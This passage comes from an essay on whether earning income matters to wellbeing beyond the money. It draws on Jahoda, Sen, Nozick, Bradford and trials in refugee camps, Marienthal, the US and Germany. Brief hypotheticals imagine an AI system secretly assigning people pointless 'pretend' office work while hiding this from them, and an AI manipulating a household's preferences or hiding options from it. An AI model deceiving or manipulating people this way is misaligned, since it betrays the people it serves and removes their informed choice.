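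In the running example, the cash household has as much money as the earning household, so Fryer's account predicts little difference between them as long as the payments are secure. If a new government could stop the payments next year, the household would find it hard to plan, even with 40,000 in the bank. The delivery household has a similar problem however reliable its deliveries are. It has everything it would have bought, but it can't save for a move or help a daughter start a business. Jahoda's account predicts that the earning household will do better than both of the others, unless they get structure, status and purpose from somewhere else.

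### Whether something else could do the same

If process matters only through its effects on people, a substitute that met the same needs would be just as good as earning. Suppose a job adds 0.6 points to the earning household's life satisfaction through routine, status and a sense of purpose, but subtracts 0.2 through toil, leaving the cash household 0.4 points behind. If the cash household gains a net 0.4 points from coaching a football team and sitting on a school board, the two households are equally satisfied.

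Jahoda doubted that this would usually work, because she thought hobbies and volunteering could provide some of the latent benefits, but rarely enough of them or regularly enough. The evidence is mixed. Paul and colleagues found that, compared with employed people, students reported only slightly fewer latent benefits and homemakers didn't differ significantly. They suggest that both groups get these benefits indirectly from employment, because education resembles a job and many homemakers are on leave from one. That is possible, but they didn't test it.

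Jahoda's theory fits retired people less well. They reported far fewer latent benefits than employed people, by 0.70 standard deviations, which is about the same gap as for unemployed people. Yet Chan and colleagues cite research in which about 70% of retirees had little change in wellbeing when they retired. One possible reason is that retirees keep most of their status, which was only 0.16 standard deviations below that of employed people. Another is that most of them chose to stop working.

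Jahoda's list may also be incomplete. In *The Benefits of Work*, Aitken, Cannon and colleagues (2023) combined data on 69,723 people to test how far the latent benefits and money explain the link between employment and wellbeing. In their statistical model, these factors accounted for the whole link with psychological distress, but only part of the link with life satisfaction. A programme that replaced everything on the list might therefore relieve people's distress but still leave them less satisfied with their lives than they would be with a job. Since the model rests largely on correlations, the unexplained part could reflect a missing benefit, flawed measurements or differences between people with and without jobs.

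A substitute would also only have to feel right. Suppose an AI system gives people office work that nobody needs and successfully hides this from them. If they feel as useful as they did in their old jobs, their needs for purpose and competence will appear fully met on psychologists' questionnaires. Someone who counts process only through its effects on how people feel would have to score the pretend job as highly as the real one.

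## The case that process is part of the value itself

The people in the pretend office are as content as they were in their real jobs, but many readers will feel that something has gone wrong for them. If those readers are right, how people get things can matter even when nobody notices a difference. Procedural value is any value that depends on how an outcome came about, whether or not anyone feels it, so it is broader than the procedural utility that Frey and colleagues looked for in survey answers.

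Some economists and philosophers think the rest of the value lies in freedom, because it matters that people decide for themselves how to live. Others think it lies in earning or achieving, because getting something by one's own efforts is better than merely having it. Both groups would rank the earning household above the delivery household, but they disagree about the cash household.

### The planner who copies the market

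Sen (2000), in *Development as Freedom*, imagines a dictator who makes every decision about production and allocation and arrives at exactly the result that free choice would have produced. Each person makes the same goods in the same way, has the same income and buys the same things. Economists usually praise markets for their efficiency, and by that standard the dictator has done equally well. Sen thinks people's freedom to decide where to work, what to produce and what to consume is still missing.

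The delivery household is in a small version of this situation, with an AI system as the planner. Sen's complaint won't weaken as AI systems get better at predicting what people want, because his planner makes no mistakes. Better prediction will weaken the most common complaint about planners, which is that they get things wrong.

Sen separates two arguments for markets. The first, which gets nearly all the attention, is that they make people richer. The second is that stopping people from trading is itself a loss to them, whatever happens to their incomes. He accepts that a government may be right to ban a trade that harms other people badly enough, but thinks the lost freedom should still count against the ban. In *Markets and Freedoms*, he proposes judging markets by what they contribute to individual freedom and where they fall short.

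His main historical evidence comes from slavery in the American South. According to the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman, enslaved people consumed at least as much as free agricultural labourers. After abolition, many planters tried to rebuild their work gangs by offering wages more than double what people had received as slaves, but generally failed. An index of consumption would not have measured what the freed workers cared about most.

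This is strong evidence against counting only goods. It is much weaker evidence that freedom matters apart from its effects on how people feel, since gang labour was brutal and people might refuse it for that reason alone. Slavery would probably score badly on self-reported wellbeing too. Testing Sen's stronger claim would require two lives that feel the same and differ only in who makes the decisions, which is why he relies on an imaginary planner.

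Standard consumer theory scores the planner's world and the market as equal because it values a set of options only by the bundle of goods the consumer would pick from it. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, points out that if every other affordable bundle disappeared, the theory would rate the consumer exactly as well off as before. He distinguishes between how much freedom people have, how much it contributes to their wellbeing, and how much it should count in judging a society. Removing the other bundles reduces people's freedom. It may also make their lives worse, but economists have often skipped that question by assuming that options matter only for what people get out of them.

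### Fasting and starving

Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but the faster could eat and chooses not to. Sen uses this contrast to introduce refined functionings, which describe what a person does together with the options they refused. He writes x/S for choosing x from a set of options S. If the set shrinks to T and the person still ends up with x, the refined functioning changes from x/S to x/T.

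In the running example, x is the 40,000 bundle. The cash household picks x from a set S that contains everything it could have bought for the same money, while the delivery household gets x from a set that contains only x. A metric that records only x gives the two households equal scores. A metric that records refined functionings can give them different scores while still measuring what people do and have.

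Comprehensive outcomes extend the idea from one person's acts to whole situations. Qizilbash (2021), in *On “Consequentialism” and the Capability Approach*, repeats Sen's example of a presidential candidate who wants to win the election fairly. A fair victory and a rigged one have the same culmination outcome, meaning the end result alone. Someone who judges everything by its results can still prefer the fair victory if the results include how the candidate won.

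This flexibility weakens an assumption economists usually make, that a person who picks x from a large set would also pick it from any smaller set that contains it. Sen says he might read *The Times* when he is free to read any newspaper, but refuse to read it if the government banned all the others. That breaks the rule if the option is simply "read *The Times*". If the description includes the alternatives, he is choosing something different in each case and the rule holds, but it then excludes little behaviour.

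An AI system that learns what people want by watching them choose can overlook the value they place on choosing. Suppose it sees a family buy porridge oats every week for a year, then starts delivering oats and cancels the family's other options. It has inferred that the family wants oats, but the family may have wanted to choose them. Sen (1997) argues in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people's preferences can depend on how a choice is made, including who makes it.

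The fasting example doesn't show that every refused option matters. A hunger strike requires access to food, because the protest lies in refusing it, but buying washing-up liquid is much the same act whether the shop stocks one brand or nine. Sen's argument therefore seems more persuasive for a choice of home, job or way of life than for most items in the 40,000 bundle.

### What people could do, and who decides

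Sen divides freedom into an opportunity aspect, which is what a person is really able to achieve, and a process aspect, which is whether the person makes the decision without interference from others. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, illustrates the process aspect with Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher. Society might have ruled out most other careers for her as unsuitable for women, a village chief might have pressured her to want what he wanted, or an official might have made the choice for her. Foster thinks any of these would reasonably change our evaluation, even if Jill would have become a teacher anyway.

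An AI system could leave suitable flats out of a household's search results, persuade the family to want whatever is in the warehouse, or place the order without asking. Only the last happens to the delivery household. But a cash household that shops through an AI assistant could suffer the first two and still appear in the statistics as choosing freely.

A measure of opportunities can miss a fault in the process. Qizilbash adapts an example of Sen's about life expectancy, in which women tend to outlive men if both are treated equally. In one society, nobody discriminates, and a woman can expect to live to 77 and a man to 71. In the other, discrimination against women brings both figures to 74. The two figures add up to 148 in each society, but the second society has no gap between them. A metric that counted only capabilities and gave some weight to equality would therefore rank the society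 that discriminates higher. Sen would typically give non-discrimination more weight than equal life expectancies.

In *Sen is not a capability theorist*, Baujard and Gilardone (2015) interpret Sen as caring so much about people's agency that he wants the public to decide what should count in evaluating a society, even if it chooses something other than capabilities. This would explain why he has refused to publish an official list of capabilities or a formula for adding them up. On this view, a developer who sets an AI system's weight on freedom without consulting the people affected repeats the planner's mistake of deciding for them, this time about how much their freedom counts.

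### Why counting options goes wrong

To include the opportunity aspect in a score, someone has to say which sets of options offer more freedom. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three rules that look hard to reject. Suppose that A and B are sets of options, and that x and y are different options:

1. Indifference between no-choice situations: {x} and {y} offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
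2. Monotonicity: {x, y} offers more freedom than {x}.
3. Independence: if x is in neither A nor B, adding x to both doesn't change how they rank.

They also assume that the ranking is transitive, so that if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. The only ranking that satisfies all of this is:

A offers at least as much freedom as B if and only if |A| ≥ |B|

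Here |A| is the number of options in A. The rules don't mention counting, but together they allow nothing else.

Suppose, for example, that a and b are sunny flats near a school, while c, d and e are damp basements. By the first rule, {a} ties with {c}, so adding b to both sides makes {a, b} tie with {b, c}. Similarly, {b} ties with {d}, so adding c makes {b, c} tie with {c, d}. This means {a, b} ties with {c, d}, so two sunny flats offer the same freedom as two damp basements. By the second rule, {d, e} offers more freedom than {d}, so adding c makes {c, d, e} offer more than {c, d}, and three damp basements therefore offer more freedom than two sunny flats.

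Pattanaik and Xu call counting options a "naive" principle, and their theorem is most useful as a warning. In the running example, counting ranks the cash household absurdly far ahead of the delivery household, because 40,000 can buy an enormous number of different bundles and the delivery household has only one. The cash household would still rank ahead if nearly all of its possible bundles were dreadful.

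The opposite approach judges each set only by its best option. Gekker and Piggins (2009), in *Evaluating Opportunities When People are Uncertainty Averse*, describe a diner who likes steak better than any other food. This approach ranks a menu with only steak above one with monkfish, lamb, risotto and salad, although the steak menu gives the diner no choice. It also ranks the cash and delivery households equally, because the best bundle available to each is the same.

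Sen replied to Pattanaik and Xu that nobody can judge freedom while ignoring what people want. He discussed their work in *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice*, and Gekker and Piggins trace his objections to the first two rules to the rules' neglect of preferences. Someone stuck with a good flat and someone stuck with a terrible one may not be equally unfree. Extra options don't always help, either. Sen's example is a car much like one already on offer but with a defective gearbox, which a buyer could reasonably say adds nothing worthwhile to the choice.

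Foster shows that the first rule is the main source of the problem. If extra options are required only not to reduce freedom, the result is either counting options or a ranking in which every set ties. If independence is also required only when options are added, not when they are removed, the ranking can stop rising at a limit, so that a twentieth flat adds nothing. The quality of the flats still can't affect the ranking as long as the first rule makes all single options tie.

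Counting both the quality and the number of options brings back the problem of weights. Suppose someone prefers a sunny flat to a plain one and a plain one to a damp one. The sunny flat alone ranks above a choice between the plain and the damp if quality comes first and the number of options only breaks ties, but below it if the number comes first. A rule that ranks one set above another only when it does at least as well on both can't rank these two. Foster also mentions averaging the number of options with a quality score, which is how many of the three flats the best one in the set matches or beats. The sunny flat scores (1 + 3)/2 and the pair scores (2 + 2)/2, so they tie.

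A more promising idea is that people value options because they may change their minds. On this approach, one set of options offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's best under every preference the person might turn out to have. This explains why a choice of sunny flats is worth more than a choice of basements. But it doesn't help with Sen's planner, because if the AI system knows for certain what the household will want, the other options have no value as a precaution. The argument gives real households a good reason to keep their options open, but only because predictions can fail.

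Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, argues that the trouble goes deeper than finding the right weights. Consider three options: buying insurance, skipping it, and getting it free. Reasonable people can disagree about whether to buy or skip, but everyone should prefer the free policy. If choice is valuable in itself, Gustafsson thinks the following should all be true:

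- A choice between buying and skipping offers better freedom than having to buy.
- Adding options that no rational person would prefer doesn't improve anyone's freedom, so {free, buy, skip} is no better than {free}.
- Adding options never makes freedom worse.
- Situations with only one option are equal in freedom, because they offer none.
- The ranking is transitive.

The conditions can't all be true. By the second and third, {free} offers freedom exactly as good as {free, buy, skip} does. That set is at least as good as {buy, skip}, which is better than {buy}. So {free} must offer better freedom than {buy}, although each has only one option. Gustafsson concludes that freedom of choice is valuable only for what it leads to.

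Peter Jones and Robert Sugden, who had proved a similar theorem, attribute the contradiction to an ambiguity. People sometimes value a set of options because it could satisfy many reasonable preferences, and sometimes because it calls for a significant act of choice. Gustafsson replies that the contradiction returns as soon as someone combines these two kinds of value into one overall value. Thomas Hurka gives up the second condition and accepts that even clearly worse options can add to the value of choosing.

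Someone who cares mainly about who decides has a good reason to side with Hurka. A household that turns down two bad policies and takes the free one makes a decision, even if an easy one, which it wouldn't do if it got the free policy automatically. Siding with Hurka means accepting that the option of a car with a broken gearbox can add a little freedom. That seems a minor concession, but it also suggests that having a choice adds little value when one option is obviously best.

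### Where holdings come from

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the best-known defence of judging holdings by their history. Nozick distinguishes historical principles of justice, based on how people came to have things, from end-result principles, based only on who has what. On his theory, people are entitled to a holding if they acquired it fairly from nature or received it from someone who was entitled to it and gave it up willingly. He adds a principle for correcting past injustices.

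Nozick's famous example is the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. A million fans each pay 25 cents to see him play, and he ends up with 250,000 dollars. If the money was fairly theirs and they paid willingly, Nozick sees no injustice in the result, however unequal it is. An outcome-only score can't represent this argument because it doesn't record where the money came from.

Nozick's theory gives more weight to consent than to work. He rejects the idea that people should have things in proportion to their merit, so the neighbours' household is fully entitled to its 6,000 worth of gifts even if it did nothing to deserve them. Whether the cash household is entitled to its payments depends on how the public fund raised the money. Nozick considers taxes on earnings to be on a par with forced labour, but he would not object to a fund made up of voluntary donations. The AI company equity that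 Altman was reportedly considering for sovereign funds could therefore meet or fail his test of consent, depending on whether the companies were free to refuse.

Even if it fails, the theory implies that someone has wronged the taxpayers or the shareholders. It doesn't follow that the household's life is going any worse, so Nozick's historical principles give little reason to lower the household's welfare score.

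How people acquired their goods is a poor basis for a complete evaluation. Sen objects that terrible famines can happen without anyone violating property rights. Many major famines occurred when food supplies were relatively good, because groups such as landless labourers and fishermen lost the means to buy food. How people acquired their goods could therefore be at most one consideration alongside what they have.

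### The experience machine

Nozick's other argument from the same book bears more directly on welfare. He imagines a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone floating in a tank, connected to the machine, might believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expects most people to refuse to connect, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not only to have the experiences that go with them. If they are right to refuse, two lives can feel the same without being equally good.

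The pretend office is a weak version of the experience machine. Its workers have real desks and colleagues, but they are wrong about whether anyone needs their work. The delivery household isn't deceived about anything, and its dinners and the friends who come round to eat them are real. If the experience machine is bad because it cuts people off from reality, that objection doesn't apply to deliveries. The machine is relevant only if part of the problem is that people in it don't do anything, because the delivery household does less than the others.

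Some philosophers suspect that people refuse the machine because they prefer the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010) by asking students to imagine that they had been in the machine all along and could now leave. About half said they would stay, whether or not he told them their real selves were rich artists. Nearly nine in ten said they would stay when he told them they were prisoners in the real world. If contact with reality mattered more than anything else, most students would have left.

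These answers weaken Nozick's argument but don't refute it. About half the students were willing to give up everything they knew for a real life, even though a preference for the familiar should have encouraged them to stay. And reality can have some value without outweighing everything else. The result is also a reason to be careful about asking today's workers whether they would like to live on deliveries, since they might refuse simply because they are used to earning.

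### Achievement

In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford gives a more precise account of what a person in the tank would lack. An achievement consists of a product and a difficult process that competently brings it about. Difficulty depends on effort, so it varies between people, and walking to the shops can be an achievement for someone recovering from a stroke. Competence requires people to understand what they are doing, which excludes a gambler who wins on a lucky number.

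Bradford thinks that achievements are valuable partly because they exercise the will and the ability to reason, and that using these capacities well is good in itself. This explains why someone might climb a mountain when a helicopter could take them to the same view, since only climbing would make reaching the summit an achievement.

By this standard, earning an income and achieving something are quite often separate. A cleaner who brings up three children on 40,000 has probably achieved a great deal, while someone paid the same for an undemanding job in a relative's firm may have achieved nothing. Choosing goods usually counts for little, since filling a shopping basket takes hardly any effort. The cash household could achieve more than the earning household if it used its free time to restore a boat or learn Arabic.

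Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978) describes a utopia where machines meet every need. Suits argues that its inhabitants would spend their time playing games, which he defines roughly as voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles. If only difficulty and competence mattered, a society that gave up work for chess and mountaineering would have lost nothing.

Many people would reply that feeding a family is a greater achievement than winning at chess because it matters more, but how much it matters depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a public fund would have paid the earning household 40,000 anyway, the children would have been fed even without the parents' 1,600 hours of work. This is true even if the parents never claimed the money. They are then more like climbers with a helicopter waiting. Their work may still be difficult, and other people may need what they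 produce, but their family would no longer depend on their wages to eat.

### Adjusting for desert

Desert concerns what people ought to get, given what they have done or what has happened to them. In *Adjusting Utility for Justice* (1995), the philosopher Fred Feldman makes the value of an outcome depend partly on desert. On his view, pleasure is better when the person deserves it and less good when they deserve pain. Pain is worse when the person deserves better.

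Suppose that each of three households gets 10 units of enjoyment from its 40,000. As a simple illustration, multiply by 1.2 if the household worked hard for its money, by 1 if it did nothing in particular to deserve it, and by 0.5 if it got the money by fraud:

| Household | Enjoyment | Multiplier | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked for the money | 10 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Received it from a public fund | 10 | 1 | 10 |
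| Got it by fraud | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |

The adjustment can change who should get something. If a holiday would give the fraudulent household 10 units of enjoyment and the working household 7, the unadjusted total is higher when the fraudulent household gets it. After the adjustment, the holiday is worth 5 if the fraudulent household gets it and 8.4 if the working household does.

Desert can depend on past fortune as well as work. On Feldman's account, people who have had less than their share deserve more. A disabled adult with a hard life might then get a multiplier of 1.3 and rank above the earning household. This avoids much of the unfairness of a flat premium on earned goods, but an official would have to assess how hard each person's life had been.

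Feldman's adjustment changes how good the world is, not how well anyone's life goes. Deserving its dinner doesn't make the working household enjoy it more. This makes the view vulnerable to Kaplow and Shavell's theorem, because the multiplier could favour jobs in a town where every resident would be better off with grants. Someone who values achievement can avoid this result by treating it as part of what makes a life good for the person living it. Everyone in a town with more achievement and slightly less enjoyment might then be better off.

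Claims based on work also compete with other kinds of claims. Baujard and Gilardone recount Sen's story of three children who want the same flute. One is the only child who can play it, one is the poorest and has no other toys, and one made it. Sen doesn't offer a formula for choosing between them. In an economy where AI systems make nearly everything, the third child's kind of claim would rarely come up, because people would rarely have made the goods they want.

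### Luck and fetishism

The usual objection to rewarding work is that success at it depends so much on luck. Suppose a translator earned 40,000 a few years ago and still works as hard as ever, but translation software has since cut that income to 20,000. If pay measured what people deserve, the translator would now deserve half as much because of something engineers did. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people don't deserve their natural talents, and that even the willingness to make an effort depends on a fortunate upbringing.

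Nozick replied that people can deserve something because of things they didn't themselves deserve. A runner can deserve a medal without deserving strong legs. This is convincing for medals, but less so for the money people need for rent, because losing a race doesn't leave anyone homeless. The reply also doesn't address the case of the translator, whose talent and effort haven't changed.

Another reply is to base desert on effort instead of pay. The translator would then deserve as much as before, and someone who looks after a parent without pay would be deserving too. But this gives up the claim that wages show who deserves what, and a metric would need to observe effort, which people can fake. Bradford's account of achievement handles differences in talent better, because a task that is easy for a gifted person may be a real achievement for someone else. But it can't remove the luck of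 having an opportunity to try.

The charge of fetishism applies here too. If difficulty is valuable even when it benefits nobody, a critic can ask why we shouldn't ban dishwashers. Defenders of freedom have an easy answer, since a ban would take away a choice. Defenders of achievement can say that difficulty is only one good among many, and that washing dishes by hand takes time that could go to a harder and more interesting task. They can add that every theory has to treat something as good without further justification, just as someone who thinks pleasure is good in itself can't explain what it is good for.

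The charge is harder to answer when it concerns earning alone. If a person earns 40,000 from a job that they didn't choose, that takes no skill or effort, and that produces nothing anyone needs, it is hard to see what is valuable about the earning apart from the money. People tend to explain why earning matters by mentioning independence, achievement, effort or being useful to others. All of these are possible without a wage, and a wage doesn't guarantee any of them.

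### Living on provision by choice

The standards of freedom and desert diverge most clearly over someone who could earn a living but would rather not. Suppose a public fund pays every adult 40,000, and an employer offers a bookkeeper a job at the same salary, which would replace the payment. The bookkeeper turns down the job and spends the year swimming and reading novels. In Sen's notation, this is a life on provision chosen from a set that also included a job. By the standard of freedom, this life lacks nothing. The bookkeeper may even be freer than the earning household if its members have to work to eat.

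If desert depends on effort, the bookkeeper has done nothing to deserve the 40,000. On Bradford's account, there is no achievement either, unless the swimming was unusually hard. If an official had forbidden the bookkeeper to work, both judgments would be the same or perhaps more lenient, since the bookkeeper would not be at fault for the year off.

Now suppose that an official assigns a second bookkeeper to the same job without asking, and that this person works hard at it for 40,000. The ranking reverses:

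| | Freedom | Desert based on effort |
|---|---|---|
| Turns down the job and lives on the fund | High | Low |
| Works hard in an assigned job | Low | High |

A metric that added 4,000 for "good process" to the score of anyone who had either chosen their way of life or worked for it would give both bookkeepers 44,000. Supporters of freedom and supporters of desert would each reject one of these awards, a disagreement that the apparent compromise hides. Anyone who wants the source of goods to count therefore has to say which value they mean.

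Political philosophers have argued about a similar case. Rawls thought that people who surf all day off Malibu should find a way to support themselves. Philippe Van Parijs replied in *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991), which defends an unconditional basic income in the name of real freedom. People resent the surfer partly because they think others are doing the work. If AI systems produce the 40,000 bundle and nobody has to work longer because the bookkeeper goes swimming, that complaint is much weaker. Someone who still thinks the bookkeeper should have less, or has a worse life, has to defend the value of effort or achievement directly.

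## Does earned income do more for people than the same income given?

Whether the bookkeeper who turned down the job deserves 40,000 is a philosophical question, but evidence can partly answer whether people in that position would be better off earning the same money. Many people already have a view on this. In an American poll that Chan and colleagues cite, 67% said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

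A clean test of earning would have one group do a job for pay and another do the same job unpaid but receive the same sum as a gift. The studies below all change the amount of work, the amount of money, or both, so they are better evidence about having a job than about earning.

### Work and cash in a refugee camp

The closest thing to a clean test is a trial that Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, ran with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar. Refugees there can't legally take formal jobs, and 78% of the sample qualified as depressed on a standard questionnaire. The researchers randomly assigned 149 blocks of the camps to one of three groups for eight weeks:

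- People in the control group got 50 taka a week (about $0.60) for answering a five-minute survey.
- People in the cash group got 450 taka a week (about $5.30) for answering the same survey.
- People in the work group got 150 taka a day for an average of three days' work a week, which also comes to 450.

The workers walked through their block four times a day and marked on picture sheets what fifteen of their neighbours were doing, such as napping or going to the market. The work took about two and a half hours per working day. The researchers explained that aid organisations needed the information to plan their services. The pay was substantial by local standards, since the average refugee had only 195 taka in savings.

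The main outcome was an index of seven measures, including depression, stress, self-worth and life satisfaction. Compared with the control group, it rose by 0.21 units in the work group and by 0.06 in the cash group, though the smaller rise could easily be due to chance. Work reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations. In a separate trial, a year of weekly counselling for Rohingya mothers reduced it by 0.15. The workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which makes it less likely that they reported feeling better just to please the researchers.

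Life satisfaction was an exception because it rose significantly in both groups. An official who looked only at that measure would have had much less reason to prefer the jobs to the cash.

At the end of the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week of work and asked for the lowest wage they would accept, using a method that gives people a reason to answer honestly. About 70% were willing to work for nothing. Most of these people could have received 200 taka for answering a short survey instead, and 55% of all the workers still preferred to work unpaid. Their answers were sincere, since nearly everyone who had wanted the extra week completed it.

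Hussam and colleagues tried to find out why work helped, with limited success. Giving some workers a calendar of their working days or a certificate that might help them find another job made no difference. Workers said they spent the rest of their time much as the cash group did. The clearest difference was in how people ranked their own value to their families. Men's rankings rose with work and fell with cash, while women's rose with both. Workers also felt worse the longer it had been since their last working day, which suggests that the work itself mattered, not just the status of having a job.

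The trial is good evidence that work can be worth more to people than its pay, but it doesn't show that people benefit more from money they earn than from money they are given, because both groups technically earned their 450 taka. The researchers worried that a handout would make people feel disempowered, so they presented the cash as payment for answering surveys. One group earned it for a few minutes a week and the other for about seven and a half hours.

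The result may not apply to the earning household either. The refugees had very little to do, the job was light and sociable, and it took up about a quarter of the earning household's hours. A warehouse job in a town with cinemas and football clubs might compare less well with cash.

### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

*Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) studies a job programme in the place where Jahoda had studied unemployment ninety years earlier. From October 2020 to March 2024, the employment service of Lower Austria guaranteed a job to every long-term unemployed resident of Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. After about eight weeks of training, some participants took subsidised jobs with private employers, but most joined a new social enterprise that did carpentry, tailoring, gardening and similar work. They earned at least the minimum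 wage for their occupation, around 1,500 euros a month. Participants could refuse a job and keep their benefits, but none refused.

The researchers sorted the 62 initial participants into pairs of similar people and randomly chose one from each pair to start their job four months early. In February 2021, when only the early starters were in work, they scored 0.68 out of 1 on an index of Jahoda's latent benefits and financial security, compared with 0.57 for those still waiting. On a general wellbeing scale, they scored 0.73 and the others 0.58. The early starters also felt more recognised by other people. The differences in time structure and collective purpose were smaller and could be due to chance, as could those in anxiety and depression. Only 43 people answered these questions, so the study could easily have missed modest effects.

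A year later, participants still scored well above long-term unemployed people in nearby towns on the latent benefits index, so their gains had outlasted the novelty of a new job.

But the participants who had started work also had higher incomes, averaging 1,280 euros a month compared with 888 for those still waiting. Financial strain improved more than any other part of the latent benefits index, and giving people an extra 392 euros a month might have done that too. Kasy and Lehner acknowledge that they couldn't test this. They doubt that the extra money explains such large effects, partly because several studies have found that cash does little for wellbeing in rich countries. Kasy also worked on a German trial in which cash improved wellbeing a great deal, although the payments were three times as large as this income gap.

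Social status followed a different pattern. People who were still waiting for their jobs rated their status at 0.61, about the same as those already working, while unemployed people in the nearby towns rated theirs at 0.50. If the comparison is sound, the prospect of a job raised people's view of their own status before they had earned anything. But only about a third of the people contacted in the nearby towns answered the survey, so those who did may not be typical.

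Until the end of 2022, the programme cost the authorities 388 euros more per participant per month than they spent on similar people elsewhere, and it raised participants' incomes by 390 euros. Measured by income alone, it roughly broke even. If the metric also counted any value in the company, recognition and activity that the jobs provided, the programme's benefits would exceed its costs.

### Cash on top of a wage

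If only work helped people, giving them cash should do little. Two recent trials in rich countries each paid people every month for three years, and their results conflict on whether the cash helped much.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on the American trial led by the non-profit OpenResearch. For three years, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month, while a control group of 2,000 received $50. The larger payments raised the average recipient's household income by about 40%. Recipients reported higher wellbeing in the first year, but by the second it was no higher than the control group's. Their participation in the labour market fell by 3.9 percentage points, and they worked one to two hours a week less on average. They spent most of the time they gained on leisure. The researchers asked about job quality in great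 detail and found no improvement.

The German trial was smaller, and its payments were more generous relative to people's needs. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) compared 107 people who received 1,200 euros a month for three years with 1,580 who didn't. All lived alone when they joined and had below-average incomes. The payments improved mental health by 0.31 standard deviations, life satisfaction by 0.43 and sense of purpose by 0.25. Eighteen months after the last payment, nearly all of the overall improvement remained. Recipients slept longer, saw more of their friends and saved about a third of the money, and they were no less likely to be in the labour force.

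The four trials changed different things:

| Trial | Difference in money | Difference in work | Effect on wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refugee camps (work compared with cash) | None | About 7.5 hours a week more | Higher, except for life satisfaction |
| Marienthal | About 390 euros a month more | A job instead of unemployment | Higher on several measures |
| United States | $950 a month more | 1–2 hours a week less | Higher in the first year only |
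| Germany | 1,200 euros a month more | No fall in participation | Higher throughout and afterwards |

Too few Americans stopped working for the lost benefits of a job to explain the gap between the American and German results. Even if each of the 4 in 100 people who left the labour market had lost a full standard deviation of wellbeing, the average would have fallen by only 0.04 standard deviations, far less than the German gain.

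Bohmann and colleagues think control over the money matters more. The American payments went to households with three members on average, so each recipient may have had little to spend as they chose. For example, a woman in a Californian pilot scheme that paid about $1,300 a month was soon supporting her toddler as well as her mother and sister, who had moved in with her after a death in the family (interview in Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?*, 2026). The German recipients could more easily use the money to change their own lives. Germany also has nearly universal health insurance and a stronger safety net, so less of the money may have had to cover emergencies.

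Saving may matter as well. Vivalt and colleagues found that the Americans spent nearly all the money or used it to work less, which would have left them little protection when the payments stopped. The Germans had savings, which might help explain why their gains lasted. These explanations are plausible, but the trials weren't designed to test them. The German result also comes from only 107 recipients, who were among the two million people who had applied for a basic income. Some of the control group may have been disappointed to miss out, although Bohmann and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain their findings.

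Neither trial compares earned money with unearned money, because most people received the cash on top of a wage. In the American sample, 58% had jobs, according to Pathways to Work, a US government database of employment research. The German trial focused on working people, according to the Frankfurt School, and the vast majority stayed in paid work, according to WU Vienna; both institutions were involved in the trial. In the running example, the German trial corresponds to comparing the earning household with an identical household that also receives 14,400 a year. Few participants were in the position of the cash household, which has no wage. To compare earned with unearned money, a trial would need another group whose employers raised their pay by 1,200 euros a month.

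The German trial is evidence against the common worry that unearned money will take away people's sense of purpose, because recipients' sense of purpose grew. Bohmann and colleagues suspect it helped that recipients kept their jobs, so the same payments might do less for people without jobs.

### Losing a job

Most evidence on people without work comes from the unemployed. Some of it uses panel surveys, which interview the same people year after year, so researchers can compare each person's answers from before and after they lost a job. Chan and colleagues report that these studies consistently find large falls in life satisfaction and mental health. The falls are bigger than the loss of income can explain, and they grow the longer someone is out of work.

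Even in a panel survey, some people may have lost their jobs because they were becoming depressed, rather than the other way around. Studying plant closures reduces this problem, because everyone at the plant loses their job whatever their state of mind. In a Danish study of closures, workers' risk of dying was 79% higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11% higher twenty years later, even though Denmark has a generous welfare state.

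Lost income still explains part of the harm of losing a job, at least in some countries. Chan and colleagues also cite a study in which plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans. Americans with savings coped better than those without, but in Europe savings made no difference. If an AI system caused a plant to close, replacing the workers' wages would probably prevent more harm in the United States than in Europe.

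Some of the harm may continue after people are earning again. A German study found lower wellbeing for at least five years after people had found new jobs, though an American study using the same methods found no lasting effect. If the German result is right, a lack of earned income can't explain all of the harm, because these people were earning again.

Adjusting for income in effect compares an unemployed person with an employed person who has the same amount of money. This resembles the comparison between the cash household and the earning household, except that an unemployed person is by definition looking for a job without finding one. Their benefits may run out, and friends may ask how the search is going. People who move from unemployment into retirement tend to become more satisfied even though their income and daily routine hardly change, so evidence about the unemployed probably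 exaggerates what the cash household would lose.

### A worse life, but an equally good day

The measured harm also depends on what researchers ask. Andreas Knabe and his co-authors, whose work Chan and colleagues summarise, found that unemployed people were much less satisfied with their lives than employed people but felt about as good over an average day. Kahneman's team found in Texas that work is one of the less enjoyable parts of most people's days, and people who lose their jobs can spend those hours on something more pleasant.

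Suppose someone with a job spends eight hours a day at work, with an average affect of 2.5, and eight hours at leisure, with an average of 4.0. Their average for the day is 3.25. After they lose the job, they have sixteen hours of leisure but enjoy it less, at an average of 3.25. Their average affect for the day is unchanged, but their survey rating of their life as a whole drops from 7.5 out of 10 to 6.5.

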